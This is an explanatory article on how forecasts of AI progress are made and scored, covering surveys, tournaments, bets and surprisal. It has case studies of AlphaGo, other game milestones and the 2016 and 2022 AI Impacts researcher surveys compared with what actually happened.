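# Which AI capabilities have most surprised forecasters, and why

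## How AI forecasts are made and how their errors are measured

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given task, or how well the best systems will score on a given test by a given date. Most early estimates were about machine intelligence in general, which made them hard to check. Since 2016, researchers, professional forecasters and volunteers have recorded many forecasts about narrower achievements, such as winning a particular game or passing a particular exam, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. Some abilities arrived late or have yet to arrive, while others arrived early, meaning before forecasters' median year (the year by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened).

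*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting methods into statistical and judgemental ones. A statistical forecast usually extends a trend. The paper's best example comes from a 1995 AI textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Few other abilities had thirty years of ratings, so for most of them the only forecasts are judgements that people gave in surveys, tournaments and bets.

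### Surveys, tournaments and bets

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning people who publish at leading AI conferences four times. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to every author it could reach from six publication venues for the 2023 survey, up from two in 2022. It contacted about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to answer, and the team paid respondents for their time. Most questions went to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents. This let the survey include more questions than one person would be willing to answer, but it also means that the forecast for any single milestone comes from far fewer people than the total number of respondents.

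Forecasting tournaments pay for accuracy. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned one from Metaculus, a website that collects, combines and scores volunteers' forecasts. Metaculus offered prizes under a scoring rule that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they really believe. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned a smaller contest from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for being right. It covered four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare AI systems. Each benchmark carried a $5,000 prize pool (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On some questions, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter, so those who felt very unsure could not record it, and this alone can make an outcome look more surprising than it was.

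The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the same questions to domain experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants also tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that can repeat old questions to check whether respondents have changed their minds. It first did so in its eighth wave, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

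AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened its survey to anyone and promoted it on Twitter and through a mailing list. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, so their median forecast is unlikely to match the field's. The median also combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, because the survey was open at the time. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

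The odds of a bet imply a probability. Someone who stakes $1,000 to win $3,000 profits on average only if the event is more than 25% likely (1,000 divided by 4,000). In a long-term bet, the odds also reflect how much each side values having the money before the bet is settled. When Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, scored her own registered predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines and wanted terms that accounted for investing and borrowing.

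| Source | Who answered | When | How many | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Researchers with papers at leading AI venues | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 352; 738; 2,778; 1,580 | When tasks, occupations and all human work become feasible for machines |
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | Volunteers, for prizes | Rounds from December 2020 to April 2021 | 25–100 per question | 111 questions on benchmarks, computing power, paper counts and economic indicators |
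| Hypermind contest | Paid forecasters | August–September 2021 | 60–70 | Best scores on four benchmarks in June of 2022 to 2025 |
| XPT | Superforecasters and domain experts | June–October 2022 | 169 | 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics |
| AI Digest survey | Self-selected followers of AI | 30 November 2024 – 20 January 2025 | 421 | Benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public concern at the end of 2025 |
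| LEAP | Experts, superforecasters, US public | Since June 2025 | About 340, 60 and 1,400 | AI's abilities, adoption and social effects, mostly for 2030 and 2040 |
| Public bets | Two parties | Any time | Two per bet | One event by one date, at agreed odds |

### Medians, intervals and resolutions

A useful forecast of a date spreads probability over many years. AI Impacts estimates this spread by asking for three points on it. Half of the respondents give a probability for each of three fixed years, and the other half give a year for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). Respondents given fixed years forecast later dates, although the two versions should agree. The 50% year is the respondent's median, and the years from 10% to 90% form an 80% interval. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true date about 80% of the time.

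Combining thousands of answers into one forecast also requires choosing a method. AI Digest takes the median of respondents' medians. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, then averages the probabilities on all the curves for each year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that such an average barely reflects extreme opinions. If one expert answers 10% and another 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second expert answers 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Whether that is better depends on whether the second expert really believed the probability was as low as 0.1%.

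Adamczewski also argues against quoting a median year on its own. His combined estimate from the 2023 survey has a median of 2073 for the automation of all tasks or occupations, but it gives a 20% chance by 2048 and reaches 80% only in 2103. That range describes the uncertainty in the pooled forecast. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%, so automation by that year would surprise the first group but not the second.

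A resolution is a ruling on the outcome of a question, made under criteria fixed in advance. Metaculus reserves the right to make that ruling for its tournament. The AI Impacts surveys have no judge, so anyone who scores their milestones has to make the rulings years later, already knowing what happened.

### Three measures of error

The most natural measure of forecast error is the number of years between the median forecast date and the event. It is easy to calculate, but it ignores how sure the forecasters were, and it can't be used for forecasts of a score on a fixed date. If the event still hasn't happened, it gives only a minimum error, which grows every year.

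A second measure is the outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. If forecasters gave a total probability of 5% to values up to and including the actual outcome, the outcome is at their 5th percentile. This measure works for scores as well as dates, and across many questions it can reveal bias, a tendency to err in one direction. If forecasts are unbiased and their distributions are neither too narrow nor too wide, outcomes should spread evenly over the percentiles, with about a tenth below the 10th and a tenth above the 90th. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested for this even spread after flipping the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress. He also tested each category of question separately, because pooling them can hide bias if forecasts are too high in one category and too low in another.

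The third measure is surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Surprisal, measured in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that forecasters gave to what happened. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability, so 5 bits is as surprising as five heads in a row. Using a logarithm matters most for unlikely events, which are the ones that surprise forecasters. If an event happens after one group gave it 6% and another gave it 1%, their surprisals are 4.1 and 6.6 bits, while squared error, a common alternative, gives them nearly equal scores of 0.88 and 0.98.

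In an invented example set in January 2020, a panel forecasts the year a program will first win a national contest for composing crosswords. The panel has little to go on, so it spreads its forecast widely. It gives a 20% chance of a win by the end of 2023, 25% by the end of 2024, 50% by the end of 2031 and 90% only by 2060. A program wins in 2024. The same panel forecasts when a program will name 95% of the birds in a fixed set of field recordings. Scores have been rising steadily, so the panel is confident. It gives 1% by the end of 2023, 3% by the end of 2024 and 50% by the end of 2026. A program reaches 95% in 2024 too.

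| Measure | Crosswords | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| Years early | 7 | 2 |
| Place in the forecast distribution | 20th–25th percentile | 1st–3rd percentile |
| Surprisal of "by the end of 2024" | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |

Crosswords are the greater surprise when the error is measured in years. Birdsong is the greater surprise by the other two measures, and by a wide margin, because the panel had given it almost no chance. Both rankings are valid. The seven-year error matters to someone planning a career around crosswords, while someone deciding how far to trust the panel should worry more about the birdsong forecast.

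Surprisal has no sign, so it needs a note on whether the event came early or late. It also depends on how narrowly the outcome is described. The panel gave 25% to a crossword win by the end of 2024 but only 5% to a win in 2024 itself, so the same win scores 2.0 bits under the first description and 4.3 under the second. For comparisons between domains, the natural choice is "by that date" for early arrivals and "still not by that date" for late ones. A forecast of 0% has infinite surprisal if the event occurs, which makes pooled probabilities safer to score than individual ones. In Adamczewski's tabulation, 0% was the median answer among respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey who gave a probability for full automation of labour within ten years.

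A high score does not prove that anyone forecast badly. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten should happen, and each of those will score 3.3 bits. Someone who later counts only those ten and leaves out the other ninety will have a convincing but invalid case against the forecaster.

### What makes a surprise look larger or smaller

All three measures treat the outcome as known, but it can be hard to establish. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first published the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

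The baseline for a forecast can also change. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) excluded o3's reported 71.7% because the model had taken the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's later table lists 55% as the score before o3's announcement and 71.7% as the score after it. The median forecast of 88% therefore implied a gain of 33 points from the lower baseline, but only about 16 from the higher one. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the survey materials gave respondents a record of 35%. AI Digest later learned that a government institute had already measured 45%, so respondents who started from the outdated figure would have tended to guess too low.

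Vague criteria let people dispute how a forecasting question should resolve even after the result is known. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Readers of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) disagreed over whether this counted. One pointed to a ban on calculators in a comment under a Metaculus question from 2022, while another found no such ban in the question's current text. Definitions can also change after a question is written. AI Digest expected to leave a question about OpenAI's rating of biological and chemical risk unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its rating scheme, but Epoch AI's final table lists the answer as yes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement over advanced AI to differing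 definitions of it, though they find that much disagreement remains when definitions match.

When scores change quickly, the measured error of a forecast can depend on a single day. Hypermind's contestants had forecast the record on MATH as of 30 June 2022, and a result published that day raised it from about 7% to 50.3%. If the result had come out a day later, the contest would not have recorded such a large surprise that year.

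A laboratory may also have a capability for months before making it public. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT sat out a question because he already knew GPT-4's unpublished score. AI Impacts asks when a milestone will be feasible, while tournament questions mostly resolve on public results. If a milestone becomes feasible in 2023 and public in 2024, a survey median of 2026 is three years too late, but measuring from the public date gives an error of only two years. When a milestone arrives later than forecast, using the public date makes the error look larger instead. Missing tests have a similar effect. Epoch AI took the 2025 outcome on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and noted that two rival models might have done better if anyone had evaluated them.

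People write forecasting questions about what already interests them. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research, because its designers wanted to track one particular picture of the future. Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks that already existed. When an ability that nobody was discussing appears, there is no forecast to compare it with and so no error to measure, though this is arguably the purest kind of surprise. The record is therefore likely to understate surprise in neglected areas.

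Memory is an unreliable way to fill such gaps, as Steinhardt's two reviews show. In 2022 he judged, from his own earlier remarks and conversations with colleagues, that the typical machine-learning researcher would have underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. A year later he compared written forecasts and found that the AI experts had done better than the generalists. He attributed some of the reversal to which experts choose to register a forecast, and some to effort, since what he had remembered as expert forecasts in 2022 came from "informal hallway conversations". People can also overrate their own foresight in hindsight. One reader of the first review thought that a score of 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance all along, then conceded that he had made no such prediction at the time.

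A recorded forecast is better evidence of what people expected than a recollection, even one from an expert who was there. If nobody recorded a forecast in a domain, later accounts of people's surprise cannot replace one.

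## Games, 2014 to 2019: Go came early and other games came late

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. For decades, programs played it worse than any other classic board game. In 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, three apprentice professionals each gave a Go program eleven free stones, and one of the apprentices still beat it, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. By 2014 the best programs played like strong amateurs.

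### What people expected of Go

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of these programs, told Wired in 2014 that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he added that he did not like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs were gaining about one dan (a step in rank) a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. Both forecasts put the win around 2024, but AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in March 2016.

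Other dated forecasts came much closer. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, gave much the same ten-year estimate in 2007 and missed by only a year. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and projected superhuman play in about four years, which was a year too early. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had helped to essentially solve a two-player form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most, though this comes from another researcher's recollection, written after AlphaGo's first win.

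The idea that everyone thought Go was a decade away comes in large part from the people who built AlphaGo. Google announced the program in January 2016 in *AlphaGo* (2016), remarking that experts had predicted it would take at least ten more years, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described the March victory as a milestone reached a decade early. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, cite three sources for the claim, one from 2000, one from 2002 and the Wired article with Coulom's estimate. But anyone who thought in 2002 that Go was at least a decade away was right. Nobody seems to have surveyed experts on the question before 2016, so the eight-year error can be attributed only to a few individuals, not to the whole field.

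The best record of a group's expectations is a Metaculus question, opened on 22 December 2015, on whether a program would beat a professional Go player during 2016. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast stood at 30% before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo and 90% afterwards. An event forecast at 30% has a surprisal of just 1.7 bits. The forecast also covered only one year, and if the chance had stayed at 30% every year, the median wait would have been about two years. These forecasters had an advantage over Coulom because it was known by late 2015 that Google and Facebook were working on Go. But they didn't know that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional in October, because DeepMind had kept the win quiet.

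### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

That professional was Fan Hui, the European champion, who lost all five formal games between 5 and 9 October 2015 but won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind published the result in late January and announced a match in March against Lee Sedol, a much higher-ranked South Korean player.

In a January forum poll, 71% of the Go players who responded expected Lee to win and another 9% thought the match was too close to call. A member reposted the results in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*. Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the program that solved draughts, told Scientific American that this was "not yet a Deep Blue moment". Deep Blue had started regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov.

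Forecasters who had no particular attachment to Go did better. On 8 March, the day before the first game, Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus gave it 64%. One superforecaster gave AlphaGo only 5% in a comment thread on Good Judgment Open, and ranked this among his five most confident forecasts out of about fifty. He argued that Fan would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two games against AlphaGo. Chess programs had taken nine years to get from beating an international master to beating Kasparov, while AlphaGo had five months between its matches with Fan and Lee. Another user replied that DeepMind had chosen the date itself and put up a $1 million prize, which would be odd if it expected to lose. The superforecaster did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions.

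AlphaGo won 4–1. The result had a surprisal of 0.6 bits for the two crowds and 4.3 bits for the dissenter. After AlphaGo won the first two games, forecasters became too confident in it. On the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, they gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one, and he won the fourth game. His win had a surprisal of 2 bits, slightly more than AlphaGo's first victory over a professional.

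### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A program could play Go perfectly if it could look ahead through every possible game. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are around 250¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of moves, compared with 35⁸⁰ for chess. Programs therefore have to search less deeply, by judging positions before the game is over, and less broadly, by ignoring unpromising moves. Hand-written rules for judging positions worked in chess but not in Go. From 2006 the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search instead. They played out many partly random games from a position, counted who won, and spent more of their search on the moves that did well.

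AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it picked the human expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then trained a copy by having it play against its own past versions, with winning or losing as the only feedback. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

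The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on human games, it memorised them, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team fixed this by generating new data through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different game, made the two errors nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

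During a match, the program ran many simulated lines of play. At each position s in a simulation it followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability and N is the number of earlier visits. The second term steers the search towards moves that look promising but that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it as

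V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. An equal mixture (λ = 0.5) worked best. After all the simulations, the program played the move it had visited most. On a single machine it won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

AlphaGo had learned first from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. The Future of Life Institute's *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance* (2017) quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, saying that it was the strongest version yet and used less computing power. After three days of training, it beat an earlier version 100–0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

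### Why the trend in Go strength misled

Bostrom and Yamashita used the same method and got dates nine years apart, so the choice of years to extrapolate from mattered. One forum member in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* estimated that Monte Carlo tree search brought a jump of five handicap stones, years of tuning added six more, and deep learning then brought a jump of four and another of five. A straight line through such a history depends on how many jumps fall within the years it covers, and it can't show when the next one will come.

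The trend also reflected limited resources, since most Go programs came from very small teams with modest hardware. DeepMind assigned 15 to 20 people, and its distributed version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Extra hardware alone raised the program's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Silver and colleagues equate 230 rating points with roughly one amateur dan, so the hardware added about three and a half dan, or three and a half years of Bostrom's trend. Some of the acceleration was also visible outside DeepMind. A Facebook program with neural networks had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Someone who refitted the trend line in early 2015 would have missed all of this, and would probably have forecast a later date than Yamashita did in 2011,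 because progress had slowed in between.

### The games in the 2016 survey

Proper group forecasts exist for other games. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the AI Impacts survey of May and June 2016, which included several game milestones. Lee had lost only weeks earlier, so the survey asked a harder question about Go, which was when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. Each milestone counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

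The table gives two versions of each forecast, in years from 2016. The median answer comes from respondents who named a year for a 50% chance, and is tabulated in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore, 2023). The pooled forecast also includes respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years.

| Milestone | Median answer | Pooled forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
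| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3 | 3.6 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 5 | 6 | Not met; AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
| Beat the best humans on new Angry Birds levels | 4 | 3 | Not met |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 10 | 8.8 | Probably met in 2020 |
| Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 5 | 6.6 | Not met by February 2023 |
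| Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 8.5 | 17.6 | Not met by February 2023 |

AI reached the poker milestone about when forecasters expected. In 2019 Pluribus, which had learned by playing against copies of itself, beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. Grace (2020) points out in *Atari early* that one of them had won the World Series of Poker main event in 2000. Nobody entered Pluribus in the World Series, but Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that all three people who judged the milestone counted it as met.

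StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which each player sees only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, and outranked 99.8% of human players. Levermore at first counted this as success, then changed his mind after a reader objected. The survey had specified the best players, and AlphaStar had beaten the champion Serral in only two games out of three, while Serral played under heavy restrictions. The milestone also required the AI to work from the pixels on the screen, which AlphaStar did not do. Another reader defended the original ruling, arguing that DeepMind had deliberately limited AlphaStar's speed and that a version without limits could probably beat anyone. That may be true, and it matters under a definition based on feasibility, but nobody has demonstrated it. The Metaculus question *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*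 closed in November 2023 without a win.

Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, was expected to be an easy game for AI. In Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016), forecasters gave AI a 60% chance of winning, but the humans won. Two years later, the contest's organisers were still asking whether AI would win that year (Renz, Ge and colleagues, 2019, *AI meets Angry Birds*). Survey respondents had put a 90% chance on success by 2022, but a later Metaculus question was still open with a median forecast of May 2026. Levermore thinks the delay is mainly because no laboratory seriously tried.

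Among these games, Atari is the survey's clearest case of a milestone met earlier than forecast, though some dispute that it was met. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Grace judged that this probably met the milestone, six years before the median forecast. Respondents had given it a 10% chance of happening by 2021, so the surprisal is at least 3.3 bits. Levermore and Alexander both list the milestone as unmet, but Alexander's table describes it as beating the "best human Atari players", whereas the survey's comparison was with professional game testers. The testers behind the baseline had about two hours to practise each game, and Grace easily found higher human scores online.

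### Practice, effort and the exceptions

Go and Atari offer an unusually clean comparison because each appears twice, once with a limit on practice and once without. Without a limit, programs beat the best Go players in 2016 and the Atari baseline in 2020. With a limit, programs had met neither milestone by 2023. The limits are severe. Grace and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A similar challenge, learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes of play, was still open on Metaculus, with an estimate of April 2026.

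This suggests that AI succeeds on time or early when it has a perfect simulator and unlimited practice, and that limits on practice delay success. The comparison is evidence that limited practice makes a task harder, but it is weaker evidence that forecasters overlooked this difficulty. They expected the restricted Go milestone to take much longer than most of the other games, and the pooled forecast puts it at about 2033.

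StarCraft fits the pattern badly, because programs can play it against themselves without limit and a well-funded laboratory worked on it for years. Angry Birds also fits badly, since a program can replay existing levels any number of times, though new levels also test whether the skill transfers. Lack of effort can explain both, if DeepMind stopped once AlphaStar was good enough, but that explanation is easy to give for any late milestone. It has some support for Angry Birds, where the work came mostly from entrants to an annual contest. In 2023, Levermore guessed there was a 40–50% chance that two of four milestones (Angry Birds, restricted Go, laundry folding and one of the Atari milestones) would have been met if top laboratories had attempted them a year earlier.

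Simulators and self-play also don't explain why AlphaGo succeeded when it did, because Go programmers had had both for decades. Silver and colleagues note that self-play had already produced a superhuman backgammon program, while similar attempts at Go had reached only a weak beginner's level on small boards. A forecaster who understood all this in 2014 would still have had to guess that a well-funded laboratory was about to put more than a dozen researchers and over a thousand processors to work on the game.

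## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, checked against events

The 2016 AI Impacts survey is the broadest early record of what AI researchers expected. It asked about 32 milestones, of which seven were games and the rest covered translation, question answering, writing, speech, images, music, programming, mathematics and robots. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered. Each milestone's forecast is based on answers from only 24 to 52 of them.

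Some respondents named years, and others gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. When Grace and colleagues pooled the two groups, 20 of the 32 milestones had a median forecast within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so the median dates for most of the milestones have now passed.

### Early in language, late in games and robotics

Alexander graded all 32 milestones in June 2023, using the year that respondents named for a 50% chance. He counted six early and six late, and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". His own table has seven or eight late ones, which is still close to an even split. Five were overdue (phone banking, laundry folding and three games), two had arrived a year late, and one had arrived half a year late.

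Despite the even split, the forecasts erred in different directions for different kinds of task. All six early milestones involve language, code, speech or video, while four of the five overdue ones involve games or laundry. Levermore (2023), who scored the same list four months before Alexander, also found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. Levermore and Alexander disagree about only one milestone, the history essay.

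The table below covers the 20 milestones outside games, robotics and mathematics. Alexander's rulings stop in June 2023, but some verdicts follow from the dates alone. A milestone that was already overdue in 2023 is late whenever it arrives, and one that respondents expected in 2026 can be at most three years early if it was still unmet in mid-2023.

| Domain | Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Arrived by June 2023? | Verdict on the 2016 median, as of December 2026 |
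|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Decipher a new language from one bilingual text | 2036 | 2032 | No | Not yet due |
| | Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | No | At most 3 years early |
| | Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2027 | No | On time at best |
| | Handle phone banking | 2022 | 2027 | No | Late |
| | Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 | 1 year late |
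| | Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| | Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| | Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | On time |
| | Explain its own moves in computer games | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| | Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | No | Not yet due |
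| Speech | Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| | Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | No | At most 3 years early |
| Images | Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 | Half a year late |
| | Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 2024 | 2027 | No | At most 1 year early |
| | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 | 5 years early |
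| Music | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | No | At most 3 years early |
| | Imitate a particular artist undetectably | 2026 | 2027 | No | At most 3 years early |
| Code | Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | 1 year late |
| | Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years early |
| Science | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | No | At most 3 years early |

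Respondents predicted that AI would reach the two mathematics milestones in 2051 and 2066. AI has since solved famous open problems, so those forecasts look decades too late.

Alexander's even split also depends on ignoring respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed years, who tended to expect later dates. When their answers are included, at least eight of the eleven milestones he lists as reached came a year or more early, and the only milestones overdue in June 2023 were three involving games and one involving laundry. By this measure, researchers in 2016 underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics.

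### Essays, translation and songs

The history essay is the survey's most impressive success, with a forecast of 2023 and an arrival in 2023, though both dates are uncertain. The essay had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, and Levermore ruled in February 2023 that AI could not yet do this. Alexander's table gives 2023, but elsewhere in the same article he writes that AI started writing such essays "last year", meaning 2022. The 2023 forecast comes from perhaps 20 of the 42 people who answered the question, who named a year and whose median was seven years. The pooled median was 9.6 years, or about 2026, three years later than the arrival date in Alexander's table.

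For translation, AI had to match someone fluent in both languages but untrained as a translator. It had to do so for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Levermore and Alexander both counted this milestone as unmet in 2023, the median year, so it was on time at best. The pooled forecast was one year later, in 2024. The word "most" makes the milestone hard to date exactly, because a system could reach this standard in German news articles years before it does in Czech contracts.

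The two song milestones need different kinds of evidence. A listening test could settle whether experienced listeners can tell an AI song from a new one by an artist such as Taylor Swift. The Top 40 milestone only requires a complete audio file of a song "good enough" to chart. Actually charting is neither necessary nor quite sufficient to show this, because plenty of good songs never chart and an AI song might chart through novelty or marketing.

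The Top 40 forecast also depended heavily on how the survey asked the question. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said ten years, but, as Levermore points out, those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. A suitable song by mid-2026 would have a surprisal of 1.0 bit under the first forecast and 1.9 bits under the second.

### The 2022 rerun

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same milestones. Only 45 of about 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016. Alexander found that nine milestones arrived earlier than this second group expected and none arrived late. His count could have been eleven, since he lists the video and transcription milestones as met when grading the 2016 survey but as unmet when grading the 2022 one.

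Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, so each of the eight has a surprisal of at least 3.3 bits. (Alexander says these eight fell outside a 90% confidence interval, but it is an 80% interval.)

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones. Respondents expected AI to play poker at World Series level in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They expected AI to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python programs in 2025, four years after Alexander's date for both. AI Impacts had kept old milestones in the survey to match the 2016 version. This may have misled respondents, because asking when something will happen implies that it hasn't happened yet. A few answered zero, but others may have decided they had misunderstood the task.

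Alexander answers this excuse by pointing to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey closed. The judges he relied on ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take about five, four and a half, five, nine and ten years. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, so the right answer to all five questions was zero years.

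Respondents were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They expected the Angry Birds milestone first, but AI had still not reached it when Alexander wrote.

This is a poor record, but some of the nine early arrivals reflect the same mistake. One product accounts for five of them, and a respondent who misjudged how soon a general chatbot would work well would have got all five wrong. The three milestones that had already happened are in some ways more worrying, because respondents could have got them right by knowing the recent literature.

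### Why the dates kept moving

Charles Platt observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away, no matter when people make them. Alexander calls this Platt's law and suggests that something similar happens with shorter forecasts. On this account, a researcher who thinks a task is hard but possible picks a number of years that conveys that. If six years sounds right in 2016, it will sound right again in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first forecast looks much better than the second, though both came from the same habit.

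The two surveys allow a test, because they were six years apart. Take a milestone that respondents in 2016 placed ten years away, in 2026:

| How far the date moved by 2022 | New forecast | Wait as of 2022 | When the wait would reach zero if the drift continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 2026 | 4 years | 2026 |
| 3 years | 2029 | 7 years | 2036 |
| 6 years | 2032 | 10 years | Never |

Movement of zero means that people stand by a date, and movement of six years means that they stand by a distance. In Alexander's comparison of all 32 milestones, the median movement was three years, exactly halfway. (The mean was only about one year, because three very distant forecasts moved 14 to 29 years closer.)

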